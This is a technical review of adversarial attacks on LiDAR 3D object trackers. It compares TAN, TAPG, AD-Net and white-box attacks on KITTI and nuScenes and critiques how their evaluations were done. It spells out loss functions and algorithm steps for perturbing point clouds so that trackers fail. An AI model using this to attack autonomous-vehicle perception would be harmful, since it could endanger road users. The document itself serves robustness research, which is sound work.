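Attacks should be compared at equal perturbation sizes, because a larger perturbation usually does more damage to any tracker. Otherwise, the ranking partly reflects size. In Tian and colleagues' transfer comparison, the Chamfer distances range from about 2 to 55. Setting the same limit for all attacks helps, but testing several limits is better because it also shows how differently models degrade as the perturbations grow. Gkillas and colleagues tested displacements of up to 5, 7 and 10 centimetres in white-box attacks on two detectors, SECOND and PointPillars. On KITTI, SECOND kept 91%, 83% and 65% of its clean mAP at these limits, while PointPillars kept 33%, 20% and 11%.

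Random noise of the same size should serve as a control, because a fragile tracker may lose accuracy even if the surrogate's gradient contributes nothing. Only the loss beyond that caused by the noise is evidence of transfer. In tests by Tian and colleagues, random noise alone lowered the Success of the single-object tracker BAT on KITTI cars from 63.3 to 58.7.

Transferability must be measured on a victim tracker other than the surrogate used to compute the perturbation. Tian and colleagues computed their transfer attack on P2B, but their main results also list P2B as a victim under black-box attacks, although that entry shows a white-box attack. The victim's similarity to the surrogate also matters. BAT uses the same voting stage as P2B, whereas M2Track predicts motion and has no such stage, so damage to M2Track is stronger evidence that a perturbation transfers broadly.

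Studies should report absolute losses along with drop rates. On KITTI pedestrians, P2B has a clean Success of 30.6 and M2Track has 58.9. A ten-point loss is therefore a drop rate of 33% for P2B but 17% for M2Track, even though average overlap fell by the same amount. One nuScenes baseline had an AMOTA of only 3.5%, so a two-point loss would be a drop rate of 57%. Absolute losses, however, can understate the damage to a weak tracker because it has few points to lose.

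Finally, results should be reported separately for each class. The overall nuScenes AMOTA averages seven classes equally, so an attack that reduces one class's score from 70 to zero lowers the overall score by only 10 points. The average can hide differences between classes even without an attack. When *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* raised the overlap threshold in its association step from 0.01 to 0.25, overall AMOTA fell from 52.7 to 43.9, while one class fell from 66.7 to 21.6 and another rose slightly.

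### LiDAR-SHIELD does not cover tracking

A shared testing tool would make these conditions easier to meet, because every attack would run through the same code with the same limits. LiDAR-SHIELD is such a tool for LiDAR object detection and semantic segmentation (assigning a class to every point), but it does not cover tracking.

The tool leaves the victim model in its own software environment and communicates with it through three web requests, which return basic facts about the model, its predictions for a given input, and the gradient of its loss. To attack detection, the tool can move, delete or add points using the gradient, or search for harmful points to add by querying the model up to 1,000 times per target. The query attack lowered SECOND's mAP on KITTI from 70.4 to 52.5.

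Gkillas and colleagues run each attack directly against its victim, so their experiments don't test transfer from a surrogate. The experiments also have no random-noise control. Extending the tool to tracking would require more than another adapter, because it treats each LiDAR frame as a separate sample with its own correct answer. A tracker's output depends on earlier frames, and an identity switch can only occur between frames. A researcher could already connect the detector from a system like AB3DMOT, but this would measure only the loss in detection performance. Measuring the effect on tracks would require running the rest of the tracker on the corrupted boxes and scoring the identities separately.

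## TAN: a generator trained on one LiDAR tracker and tested on two others

In *Transferable Adversarial Attack on 3D Object Tracking in Point Cloud*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) report what they believe to be the first study of attack transfer between LiDAR trackers. They trained a neural network called TAN (transferable attack network) to perturb P2B's input, then applied it to BAT and M2Track without further training. Averaged over four KITTI classes, TAN cut Success by 48% on P2B, 45% on BAT and 39% on M2Track. All three are single-object trackers, so identity switches could not occur.

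### A network that outputs perturbations

Unlike PGD, which starts over for every frame, TAN does the heavy computation once, during training. After that, each frame requires only one pass through TAN's generator network $G$ and no gradients from any tracker.

The input $\mathbf{x}$ is P2B's search area of 1,024 points. The generator outputs one 3D offset for each point:

$$\boldsymbol{\Lambda} = G(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\Lambda}.$$

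$G$ has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder, PointNet++, summarises small groups of neighbouring points, then groups of those groups, until a few features describe the whole area. The decoder interpolates these features back to the individual points, with skip connections that supply the fine detail lost in the summaries. The perturbation moves points without adding or removing any, and it does not alter the template.

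During training, Liu and colleagues ran P2B twice on each example, once with $\mathbf{x}$ and once with $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$. The clean run gives a score $S^c$ and a feature vector $F^c$ for each of P2B's candidate boxes. The perturbed run gives scores $S^a$, features $F^a$ and headings $\theta^a$. A loss compares the outputs of the two runs, and its gradient passes back through P2B to the generator. P2B's weights are frozen, so only the generator is updated.

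The loss pushes P2B away from its own clean prediction, whether or not that prediction was right, because the loss does not include the target's true box.

### The three drift losses

The main term concerns the candidates' scores. Let $p_{\text{cen}}$ be the candidate with the highest clean score, and let $d(p)$ be the distance from candidate $p$ to it. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = \max_{d(p) \le r} S^a[p] \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\Big( \max_{d(p) > r} S^a[p] + \max_{d(p) > \gamma} S^a[p] \Big),$$

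with $r = 0.35$ and $\gamma = 0.65$. The loss falls when nearby candidates score lower or when distant ones score higher. Liu and colleagues first tried using only the candidates beyond $\gamma$, but point clouds are so sparse that there was often almost nothing out there to promote.

A candidate beyond $\gamma$ is also beyond $r$, so it can count in both subtracted terms. If the best scores are 0.9 near the centre, 0.6 between $r$ and $\gamma$, and 0.2 beyond $\gamma$, the loss is 0.5. Raising the middle score to 0.8 lowers the loss to 0.4, while raising the far score to 0.8 lowers it to 0.1.

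If the radii are in metres, they almost match the ones used to train P2B. Qi and colleagues trained it to give high scores to candidates within 0.3 metres of the true centre and low scores to those more than 0.6 metres away, whereas the attack loss favours nearly the opposite scoring.

The feature term pushes the internal description of the target away from its clean version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fea}} = -\big\| F^c[p_c] - F^a[p_a] \big\|_2 .$$

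Here $p_c$ and $p_a$ are the highest-scoring candidates within $r$ of the centre in the clean and perturbed runs.

The angle term pulls the heading of the predicted box towards 0 or $\pi$, whichever is closer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ang}} = \begin{cases} |\theta^a[p_a]| & \text{if } |\theta^a[p_a]| < \pi/2 \\ \pi - |\theta^a[p_a]| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Liu and colleagues included this term because a wrong heading reduces the overlap with the true box and could mislead a motion planner. But the formula doesn't include the true heading. Qi and colleagues describe the rotation of a P2B candidate as an offset. If $\theta^a$ is that offset, zero would mean that the car has kept its previous heading, which is usually about right. At $\pi$ the box faces backwards, so a planner might predict that the car will drive in the opposite direction, but the box fills the same space, so Success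 would not change. It is therefore not obvious how this term lowers Success, though it did in the experiments.

The full loss adds a penalty on the size of the perturbation:

$$\mathcal{L} = 2.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{fea}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ang}} + 5\,\|\tilde{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|_2 .$$

As written, the penalty is the same for moving all 1,024 points by 5 centimetres as for moving a single point by 1.6 metres. It discourages large perturbations but sets no maximum. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) trained similar generators against image models and rescaled every output to stay within a fixed limit. TAN has no such step. Liu and colleagues call its perturbations imperceptible based on pictures and report no distances. When Tian and colleagues later rebuilt TAN, it was the most visible of the three black-box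 attacks they compared.

### Why other trackers might share these weaknesses

Liu and colleagues chose the three targets because they expected other trackers to have them too. Trackers usually use the highest classification score to place the box, every network has intermediate features, and the output is always a box with a heading.

This describes BAT well. Zheng and colleagues built it on P2B, so each of TAN's three terms has a direct counterpart in BAT.

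The argument is harder to apply to M2Track because that tracker predicts the target's motion directly and has no scored candidates. It also extracts features with PointNet, a simpler network than PointNet++.

However, a large loss on M2Track need not come from a shared weakness. Tian and colleagues noticed that their version of TAN tended to shift the whole cloud in one direction. If the target's points all move, a tracker that moves its box along with them is working properly. M2Track may be especially sensitive to such shifts because it estimates motion from two consecutive frames. The displacement cancels out if both frames shift equally, but if the attacker perturbs only the newer frame of each pair, every pair contains a false displacement and the errors could add up. Liu and colleagues do not specify which frames they perturbed for M2Track.

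### Results on KITTI

The table shows Success before and after the attack, with the drop rate in brackets. The frame counts are the ones Qi and colleagues list for the same test split.

| | Test frames | P2B (surrogate) | BAT (unseen) | M2Track (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6,424 | 59.9 → 33.6 (44%) | 62.0 → 36.0 (42%) | 67.2 → 34.4 (49%) |
| Pedestrian | 6,088 | 31.2 → 11.6 (63%) | 43.5 → 25.6 (41%) | 60.8 → 35.6 (41%) |
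| Van | 1,248 | 40.7 → 24.1 (41%) | 51.8 → 21.9 (58%) | 52.7 → 36.8 (30%) |
| Cyclist | 308 | 28.7 → 14.4 (50%) | 29.5 → 19.2 (35%) | 71.5 → 46.7 (35%) |
| Average of the classes | | 40.1 → 20.9 (48%) | 46.7 → 25.7 (45%) | 63.1 → 38.4 (39%) |

(The running text of the paper gives BAT's average under attack as 23.3, but its class scores average 25.7.)

Liu and colleagues trained all three trackers themselves. The trackers' clean scores are within about four points of the published ones in every class, so poor training doesn't explain the losses. Average Precision fell by similar proportions, from 53.7 to 27.6 for P2B, from 63.9 to 35.5 for BAT and from 82.5 to 51.8 for M2Track.

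By average drop rate, the attack weakens as the victim becomes less like P2B, as expected, but this pattern depends on the measure. The absolute losses run in the opposite order, at 19 points for P2B, 21 for BAT and 25 for M2Track. The averages also count each class equally, even though cyclists make up only 2% of the frames. Weighting the classes by their number of frames gives drop rates of about 49% for P2B, 43% for BAT and 44% for M2Track, so the attack transfers about equally well to BAT and M2Track even though BAT is more closely related to P2B.

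The effect on each class wasn't consistent across trackers either. Vans were the most affected class for BAT and the least affected for M2Track. For P2B, pedestrians were the most affected, perhaps because a box that is 65 centimetres off can miss a pedestrian entirely while still covering much of a car. But for BAT and M2Track, pedestrians were affected no more than cars.

Some of the damage is also milder than one would guess from the drop in Success. M2Track's Precision on cyclists fell from 93.4 to 76.9, which means its average centre error rose from about 0.13 to 0.46 metres (counting any error above two metres as two). It was mostly still following the cyclist, but with a badly placed box. P2B's Precision on pedestrians fell to 21.6, an average error of about 1.6 metres on the same basis, so it had lost many of them.

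### Which losses did the work

Liu and colleagues also trained versions of TAN with fewer terms and tested them on P2B. The classification term alone lowered average Success from 40.1 to 24.2, a drop of 15.9 points, compared with 19.2 for the full attack. Adding the feature term lowered it to 23.1, and then adding the angle term lowered it to 20.9.

Of the two smaller terms, the feature term lowered P2B's Precision by another 4.1 points but its Success by only 1.1, so it mainly pushed the box's centre further away. The angle term lowered Success by 2.2 points and Precision by 0.8. This is plausible because the angle term acts on the heading, and Precision does not depend on heading.

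These tests show that each addition helped against P2B, at least in the order Liu and colleagues added them. They do not show that any of the terms improves transfer, because there are no corresponding results for BAT or M2Track. The classification term alone might transfer just as well, or the feature term might matter much more on an unseen tracker than on P2B. The shared-target explanation is reasonable, but Liu and colleagues did not test it directly.

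### A reusable generator is not a universal perturbation

TAN's generator produces a different output for every search area, so the attack isn't universal, even though it uses the same generator weights for every scene. Liu and colleagues followed Qi and colleagues' division of KITTI, with drives 0 to 16 for training and drives 19 and 20 for testing, so the generator worked on drives it had never seen.

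Poursaeed and colleagues built both kinds of attack from similar networks, which makes the difference easy to see. For a universal perturbation, they gave the generator a fixed random pattern $\mathbf{z}$ and added the result to every image:

$$\mathbf{v} = G(\mathbf{z}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{v} \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{x}.$$

Once training ends, $\mathbf{v}$ is a fixed image, and the attacker no longer needs the generator. One such perturbation altered the image classifier VGG-16's prediction on 83.7% of test images while changing no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. For an input-dependent attack, the generator receives the image itself, so the perturbation becomes $G(\mathbf{x})$. TAN is also input-dependent.

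Papers use the term "universal" differently. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) counts input-dependent generators as universal because the trained generator works for any image. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) treats generators as a separate category. An attack called "universal" may therefore be either a fixed perturbation or a fixed network.

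A fixed perturbation can be prepared before the scene exists, but TAN has to receive each search area, compute the offsets and return the altered points before the tracker processes them. It also needs the location of the search area, which in these trackers depends on the victim's previous box. So although the attack doesn't need the victim's weights, as tested it has to follow the victim's output from frame to frame.

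A fixed perturbation also needs a rule for matching offsets to points, because the points of a cloud have no fixed order. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the shape of the template to match them in *Topology-aware universal adversarial attack on 3D object tracking*.

### AD-Net removes points from the template

An earlier generator attacked the template, the other input of a Siamese tracker. In *Adversary distillation for One-Shot attacks on 3D target tracking*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced AD-Net, which deletes points from the template without moving the rest. Its network uses the template's PointNet++ features and their similarity to the search area to give each point a probability of being kept, then randomly keeps or deletes the point according to that probability. This binary choice would block the gradient, so they trained the network with a smooth approximation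 of it.

Like TAN, AD-Net produces its result in one pass. Qi and colleagues found that most of P2B's failures without any attack began with too few points in the first template, which suggests that deleting points should work. Deletion is also more realistic, because every remaining point is one that the laser recorded. However, M2Track has no template to thin out, so AD-Net would need some adaptation to attack it. Wang and colleagues report that AD-Net misled popular trackers on KITTI.

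*Joint Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later combined the two operations, deleting some of the template's points and moving others. This lowered the Success of several single-object trackers by 30.2% on average and their Precision by 35.4%.

### One surrogate, two test drives

P2B was TAN's only surrogate, so it isn't known whether a generator trained on M2Track would fool P2B as well as the P2B-trained one fooled M2Track. TAN could also have been trained against several trackers at once, as Poursaeed and colleagues had done with image models by adding up the losses of all the targets. All three trackers learned from the same KITTI drives, and a tracker trained on other data might share fewer of P2B's weaknesses.

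There was no random-noise control either. Noise lowered BAT's Success on cars by less than five points in Tian and colleagues' tests, far less than the 26-point drop under TAN, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole drop. But their noise was smaller than the perturbations from their version of TAN, and larger noise would presumably lower Success more.

All the scores come from two drives in one dataset, and there is some evidence that an attack's effect can vary between datasets. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a different attack on KITTI and nuScenes in *Adversarial Geometric Attacks for 3D Point Cloud Object Tracking*. In black-box tests, the attack lowered BAT's Success by up to 47.0% on KITTI but by no more than 22.5% on nuScenes.

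The implications for multi-object tracking are the hardest to judge. P2B searches around its own previous box and adds the points inside that box to its template, so an error in one frame corrupts both the search area and the template in the next. In tests without an attack, Qi and colleagues found that centring each search area on the true previous box instead of P2B's own raised Success on cars from 56.2 to 82.4. TAN's training loss covers a single frame, but its test scores include the errors that build up afterwards, and Liu and colleagues did not separate the single-frame effect from this build-up. A tracker such as AB3DMOT runs its detector on the whole sweep in every frame, so a misplaced box does not change the area the detector covers in the next frame. The same offsets might do much less lasting harm there.

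## TAPG: six attacks compared on four LiDAR trackers

Liu and colleagues tested TAN on one dataset and without a random-noise control. Tian and colleagues (2024, revised October 2025) added a second dataset and the control. They ran six attacks on four single-object LiDAR trackers (P2B, BAT, STNet and M2Track), training each tracker separately on KITTI and nuScenes. Three of the attacks (FGSM, PGD and C&W) had full access to the victim tracker. The others were random noise, a rebuilt version of TAN, and a new attack, target-aware perturbation generation (TAPG), which uses P2B as its surrogate. On KITTI cars, TAPG lowered the Success of the other three trackers by 9% to 21%, but on nuScenes cars it did little more damage than noise.

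### A loss for each tracker design

Tian and colleagues defined three losses for the four trackers. Their attacks minimise the loss $\mathcal{H}$. When it reaches zero, the predicted box should overlap too little with the true box to count as correct.

For M2Track, which predicts motion directly, the loss is

$$\mathcal{H} = \big\|\mathbf{m} - (\mathbf{m}^* + \mathbf{s})\big\|_1 ,$$

where $\mathbf{m}$ is the shift of the box's centre that M2Track predicts, $\mathbf{m}^*$ is the true shift, and $\mathbf{s} = (w, l, h)$ is the target's size. The attack tries to make M2Track report the true motion plus one full box width, length and height. The height alone would be enough, because a box lifted by its own height shares no volume with the true box, whichever way either one faces. For a car 1.6 metres wide, 3.9 metres long and 1.5 metres high, the false displacement is about 4.5 metres, so the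 attack aims well past the point of failure.

STNet takes the target's position from the highest response on its bird's-eye-view map. The attack loss for STNet pushes the map to peak away from the object.

P2B and BAT both output the highest-scoring candidate box, so an attack loss can only work by changing the candidates' scores or moving the winning box. This is less direct than attacking M2Track, because a small change in the scores does not affect the output until another candidate overtakes the winner. White-box results therefore depend on the losses as well as the trackers, and a tracker may look robust only because its loss is hard to optimize.

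### How TAPG builds a perturbation

Tian and colleagues chose P2B as the surrogate because it was the first tracker of its kind to learn the task end to end and its code and weights are easy to get. For each frame, TAPG works as follows.

1. P2B predicts the target's box in the clean point cloud.
2. TAPG gives every point inside that box a small random displacement and leaves the other points alone. Call the result $\tilde{\mathbf{P}}$.
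3. It then learns a further displacement $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, which starts at zero. In each iteration, a random mask $\mathbf{G}$ of ones and zeros splits $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ into two parts, $\mathbf{G} \odot \boldsymbol{\delta}$ and $(1 - \mathbf{G}) \odot \boldsymbol{\delta}$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.
4. It takes one gradient step to reduce

$$\mathrm{CD}(\tilde{\mathbf{P}} + \boldsymbol{\delta},\, \mathbf{P}) + \lambda \Big[ \mathcal{H}(\tilde{\mathbf{P}} + \boldsymbol{\delta}) + \mathcal{H}(\tilde{\mathbf{P}} + \mathbf{G} \odot \boldsymbol{\delta}) + \mathcal{H}(\tilde{\mathbf{P}} + (1 - \mathbf{G}) \odot \boldsymbol{\delta}) \Big].$$

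5. It draws a new mask and repeats, stopping when the loss rises or the iterations run out.

The Chamfer distance (CD) keeps the perturbation small. The three terms in brackets optimize the whole perturbation and each of its two parts to mislead P2B. The mask splits the perturbation by coordinate rather than by point, so a point's sideways shift can be in one part and its vertical shift in the other.

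Tian and colleagues first wrote this as an exact problem with a penalty on the number of perturbed coordinates and an average over every possible split. That problem is too hard to solve directly, so the steps above approximate it, with some side effects. As printed, the algorithm applies the box only to the random starting displacement, so later steps can also move background points, and only the distance term limits that movement. Each iteration also uses a new split, so an unlucky split can raise the loss and make TAPG stop early.

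The attack also relies on P2B to find the target. If P2B's box lies beside the target, the attack applies the starting displacement to the wrong points.

### Why a random split might help transfer

TAPG takes its random split from *Generating Transferable 3D Adversarial Point Cloud via Random Perturbation Factorization* by He, Liu and colleagues (2023). They attacked classifiers, which name the object in a point cloud, such as a bottle or a bed, rather than trackers. They took 250 perturbations that fooled the classifier PointNet, split each at random into two parts, and applied the parts separately. About 84% of the parts still fooled PointNet under the smaller of two size limits, and about 92% did under the larger.

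This matters because a perturbation that only just fools its surrogate tends to transfer poorly. An attacker can't easily measure how far a perturbation has gone past the boundary where the surrogate starts to fail, because the boundary has no formula. But He and colleagues argue that if each part of the perturbation crosses the boundary alone, the whole has probably gone well beyond it.

A linear approximation gives an idea of how far. Suppose the surrogate fails when $\mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta} > b$, for some direction $\mathbf{w}$ and threshold $b$. If both parts cause a failure, then

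$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta} = \mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{G} \odot \boldsymbol{\delta}) + \mathbf{w} \cdot \big((1 - \mathbf{G}) \odot \boldsymbol{\delta}\big) > 2b ,$$

so a second model with the same $\mathbf{w}$ will also fail if its threshold is anything up to $2b$. Of course, doubling an ordinary perturbation would achieve the same thing. What the split adds is that the condition has to hold for many different splits, which rules out perturbations that depend on one or two coordinates. The damage has to come from many points at once, and then it matters less if another model ignores some of them.

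The split helped considerably in experiments by He and colleagues. They measured how often perturbations computed on one classifier fooled another, averaged over all pairs of four networks. Under the smaller limit, their attack scored 40.2%, compared with 30.8% for the best earlier method and 12.4% for GeoA3, which they had used to create the original 250 perturbations. But when perturbations computed on one version of PointNet++ were tested on a network called DGCNN, the best earlier method fooled it 39.6% of the time and theirs 24.3%.

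Some of the improvement may also come from larger perturbations, since attacks with the same upper limit don't necessarily make changes of the same size. When the limit rose from 0.18 to 0.45, GeoA3's score hardly changed (12.4% to 12.5%), which suggests that its perturbations were already well inside the smaller limit. The new attack's score rose to 46.8%, so its perturbations probably grew with the limit.

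### Results on KITTI

The table gives Success on KITTI, with the drop rate in brackets. It leaves out P2B, the surrogate for both TAPG and TAN.

| | BAT, cars | STNet, cars | M2Track, cars | BAT, pedestrians | STNet, pedestrians | M2Track, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.3 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 41.3 | 46.9 | 58.9 |
| Random noise | 58.7 (7%) | 65.2 (3%) | 66.0 (2%) | 40.0 (3%) | 40.7 (13%) | 58.4 (1%) |
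| TAPG | 53.3 (16%) | 61.5 (9%) | 53.6 (21%) | 33.2 (20%) | 38.0 (19%) | 52.5 (11%) |
| TAN, rebuilt | 37.7 (41%) | 53.6 (20%) | 38.4 (43%) | 11.6 (72%) | 13.8 (71%) | 18.3 (69%) |
| White-box FGSM | 61.3 (3%) | 63.3 (6%) | 54.0 (20%) | 33.9 (18%) | 40.5 (14%) | 43.1 (27%) |
| White-box C&W | 56.1 (11%) | 65.2 (3%) | 57.0 (16%) | 26.9 (35%) | 46.0 (2%) | 48.4 (18%) |
| White-box PGD | 43.1 (32%) | 21.4 (68%) | 6.6 (90%) | 14.7 (65%) | 4.9 (90%) | 4.7 (92%) |

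For cars, TAPG lowered Success by 5.4 points more than noise did on BAT, 3.7 on STNet and 12.4 on M2Track. This is reasonable evidence of transfer, and the largest effect was on M2Track, which has no voting stage. This may be because M2Track is sensitive to false motion, and random displacements of many points tend to cancel out while coordinated ones do not.

The pedestrian results are weaker than the drop rates suggest. STNet lost 8.9 points under TAPG, but it lost 6.2 under noise alone.

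Tian and colleagues emphasise that TAPG did more damage than white-box FGSM and C&W. For the three trackers in the table, this is true on cars but not consistently on pedestrians. M2Track's Success on pedestrians, for example, fell to 43.1 under FGSM but only to 52.5 under TAPG. Doing more damage than C&W is also a modest achievement, because C&W is designed to keep its changes small. (The paper's text gives STNet's Success on cars under C&W as 56.08, which is BAT's figure.)

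White-box PGD cut STNet's Success on cars by 68%, compared with 32% for BAT, even though STNet looks quite robust to transfer attacks on cars. Low damage from a P2B-based attack may therefore mean that a tracker is unlike P2B rather than hard to fool.

### The rebuilt TAN is not quite the original

TAN degraded tracking more than TAPG in every KITTI comparison. Tian and colleagues rebuilt TAN from its description because its code was not available. Their version matches the original fairly well on cars, with drop rates of 39% for P2B, 41% for BAT and 43% for M2Track, each within six points of the original. P2B's Precision on cars under TAN was 41.4 in both papers.

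On pedestrians, the original TAN cut Success by 41% on both BAT and M2Track, while the rebuilt one cut it by 72% on BAT and 69% on M2Track. This may be because TAN's training penalises large perturbations without forbidding them, so two training runs can settle on different sizes. The rebuilt TAN's pedestrian figures do not confirm the original ones.

Tian and colleagues attribute TAN's advantage over TAPG to its offline training on a large amount of data. They also note that TAN needs a separate generator for each class and that its perturbations are easier to see. The more visible perturbations suggest that TAN moves the points further, which could also explain its advantage. On pedestrians, TAN may also benefit from perturbing the whole search area, because it doesn't have to identify which points belong to the target. P2B's clean Success on pedestrians is only 30.6, so its box must often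 miss the person whose points TAPG is supposed to perturb.

### The box does more than the split

Tian and colleagues removed the box, the random split, or both from TAPG to find out which part matters. The table shows Success on KITTI cars.

| | BAT | STNet | M2Track | P2B (surrogate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 51.3 |
| Split only | 59.8 | 65.5 | 63.6 | 45.1 |
| Box only | 55.9 | 65.4 | 54.1 | 46.4 |
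| Both | 53.3 | 61.5 | 53.6 | 41.6 |

Concentrating on the target caused most of the drop in performance for BAT and M2Track. Adding the box alone lowered M2Track's score by 10.2 points and BAT's by 6.0. This makes sense for M2Track, which separates the target's points before predicting motion and so discards most changes to the background.

The split was meant to improve transfer, but it had its largest effect on P2B, the surrogate. Adding it to the box lowered P2B's score by 4.7 points, STNet's by 3.9, BAT's by 2.6 and M2Track's by 0.5. The split seems to strengthen the attack on P2B, and some of that gain carries over to the other trackers. The drop on STNet is the best evidence that it helps transfer, though even there the split had almost no effect without the box. Tian and colleagues give no perturbation sizes for these variants, so it is also possible that the more damaging ones simply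 moved LiDAR points further.

The random starting displacement remains in the final perturbation, and none of these variants tests it alone. It probably explains little of the damage to M2Track, because the noise control also moved the target's points by several centimetres and M2Track's score fell by only 1.6 points.

### Larger perturbations transferred better

On KITTI cars, the rebuilt TAN, computed on P2B, lowered BAT's Success to 37.7, while PGD with full access to BAT lowered it only to 43.1. This is surprising because PGD should have done at least as much damage as TAN if both attacks had the same size limit and PGD worked well.

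The attacks had no common perturbation limit. Tian and colleagues also used FGSM, PGD and C&W to compute perturbations on P2B, then applied them to the other three trackers. The table lists these transfer attacks from the smallest to the largest Chamfer distance.

| | BAT | STNet | M2Track | Chamfer distance | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W from P2B | 62.8 | 68.0 | 63.0 | 2.2–2.6 | 0.13–0.67 |
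| FGSM from P2B | 61.5 | 66.4 | 65.9 | 4.7–5.3 | 0.09 |
| TAPG | 53.3 | 61.5 | 53.6 | 4.2–7.7 | 0.18–0.21 |
| Random noise | 58.7 | 65.2 | 66.0 | 12.8–13.0 | 0.09 |
| PGD from P2B | 37.0 | 38.7 | 34.7 | 38.6–55.0 | 0.62–0.64 |

TAN is missing from this comparison, but Tian and colleagues found that it had larger distances than their other two black-box attacks, noise and TAPG. Its Chamfer distance must therefore be above 13, the value for noise, and at least twice TAPG's on BAT.

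The noise row helps interpret the odd scale of the Chamfer distances. Moving every coordinate by 5 centimetres moves each point by $0.05\sqrt{3} = 0.087$ metres, which matches the Hausdorff distance for noise. If the Chamfer distance is a sum of squared distances over 1,024 points, counted in both directions, it can be at most $2 \times 1024 \times 0.0075 = 15.4$, not far above the reported 13. On this reading, PGD from P2B displaced points by roughly 15 centimetres, with the worst ones more than 60 centimetres from the original surface, so the perturbation is hard to call imperceptible.

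PGD from P2B was also the strongest transfer attack in the paper. It did more damage than the rebuilt TAN on all three trackers, by 15 points on STNet, even though it uses no special technique for transfer. FGSM from P2B did no better than noise, and STNet's Success was slightly higher under C&W from P2B than with no attack. Size clearly matters a great deal, but it isn't the only factor. TAPG did more damage than noise with about half the Chamfer distance or less, although its Hausdorff distance was twice as large. Testing PGD at TAPG's size would show how much TAPG's two techniques add, but Tian and colleagues report PGD transfer at only one size.

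However, size may not fully explain the result on BAT. PGD lowered BAT's Success to 37.0 using P2B's gradient, but only to 43.1 using BAT's own. Unless the two runs used different settings, BAT's own gradient was less effective for the attack, and BAT is more vulnerable than its white-box result suggests. The white-box PGD row in the KITTI table therefore does not show the worst case.

### On nuScenes, most of the transfer disappears

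| | BAT, cars | STNet, cars | M2Track, cars | BAT, pedestrians | STNet, pedestrians | M2Track, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40.8 | 40.6 | 57.2 | 27.2 | 28.9 | 34.8 |
| Random noise | 37.9 (7%) | 39.1 (4%) | 55.5 (3%) | 25.9 (5%) | 27.3 (6%) | 34.8 (0%) |
| TAPG | 37.4 (8%) | 39.6 (2%) | 53.6 (6%) | 21.1 (23%) | 22.7 (21%) | 33.4 (4%) |
| TAN, rebuilt | 35.2 (14%) | 36.7 (9%) | 51.5 (10%) | 21.8 (20%) | 23.7 (18%) | 28.5 (18%) |
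| White-box PGD | 32.4 (21%) | 38.9 (4%) | 12.5 (78%) | 13.7 (50%) | 10.7 (63%) | 12.3 (64%) |

On nuScenes cars, BAT lost 0.5 points more under TAPG than under noise, and M2Track lost 1.9 points more. STNet did slightly better under TAPG than under noise. The nuScenes car results in their table don't support Tian and colleagues' claim that TAPG significantly outperforms noise on both datasets. TAN was a little more effective, lowering the three trackers' scores by 2.4 to 4.1 points more than noise did.

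Transfer is stronger for pedestrians. TAPG lowered the scores of BAT and STNet by nearly 5 points more than noise did, and by slightly more than TAN did. On M2Track, it lowered the score by 1.3 points more than noise.

Differences of a point or two are hard to interpret because the tables give one value for each combination, with no estimate of random variation, and some scores rose under attack. On nuScenes pedestrians, white-box C&W raised M2Track's Precision from 60.4 to 63.1. If an attack with full access to the tracker can appear to improve it by almost 3 points, a 2-point loss under a transfer attack may mean very little.

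### Does sparse data train more tolerant trackers?

Tian and colleagues think that nuScenes trackers are more robust mainly because the data are sparser, so a tracker trained on them learns to accept points that have shifted within a certain range. Yao and colleagues also found smaller performance losses on nuScenes with a different attack, which moves points on strongly curved parts of the surface and slightly rotates the whole cloud. But neither result shows that sparse training data causes the difference.

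Random noise is the simplest test of whether nuScenes trackers have learned to tolerate small shifts, because it doesn't depend on a gradient or a surrogate. If they have, noise should do proportionally less harm to them. On cars, drop rates were similar on both datasets for BAT (7.2% on KITTI and 7.0% on nuScenes), STNet (3.1% and 3.5%) and M2Track (2.3% and 3.0%). Only P2B fits the explanation, with 9.3% and 4.6%. On pedestrians, STNet's drop rate was lower on nuScenes (13.2% and 5.7%), but BAT's was higher (3.2% and 5.1%).

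The white-box PGD results give another reason to doubt that sparse data makes trackers robust. PGD cut M2Track's Success by 78% on nuScenes cars, not much less than the 90% on KITTI, so training on sparse data did not make M2Track robust. It cut STNet's Success by 68% on KITTI cars and only 4% on nuScenes cars, but by 63% on nuScenes pedestrians. Pedestrians usually return fewer points than cars at the same distance, so if sparseness made trackers tolerant, one would expect PGD to do less damage on pedestrians than on cars. A pedestrian's smaller box exaggerates the loss of overlap, but STNet's Precision shows the same contrast, falling from 44.4 to 42.7 on cars and from 55.5 to 22.2 on pedestrians.

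The gap could have other explanations. A target with few points gives the attacker fewer coordinates to change, whatever the tracker has learned. The clean scores are also much lower on nuScenes, so an attack has fewer correctly tracked targets to make the tracker lose. The targets it still follows are probably the easier ones, which may be harder to disrupt.

An experiment on KITTI alone could separate learned tolerance from the effect of having fewer points to attack. Researchers would thin the point clouds to the density of nuScenes, retrain one copy of each tracker on the thinned data, and keep another copy trained on the full data. They would then attack both copies on the same thinned test frames, with the same limit on perturbation size. If Tian and colleagues are right, the attack should lower the retrained copy's score by a smaller fraction of its clean score.

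## One perturbation reused across objects and scenes

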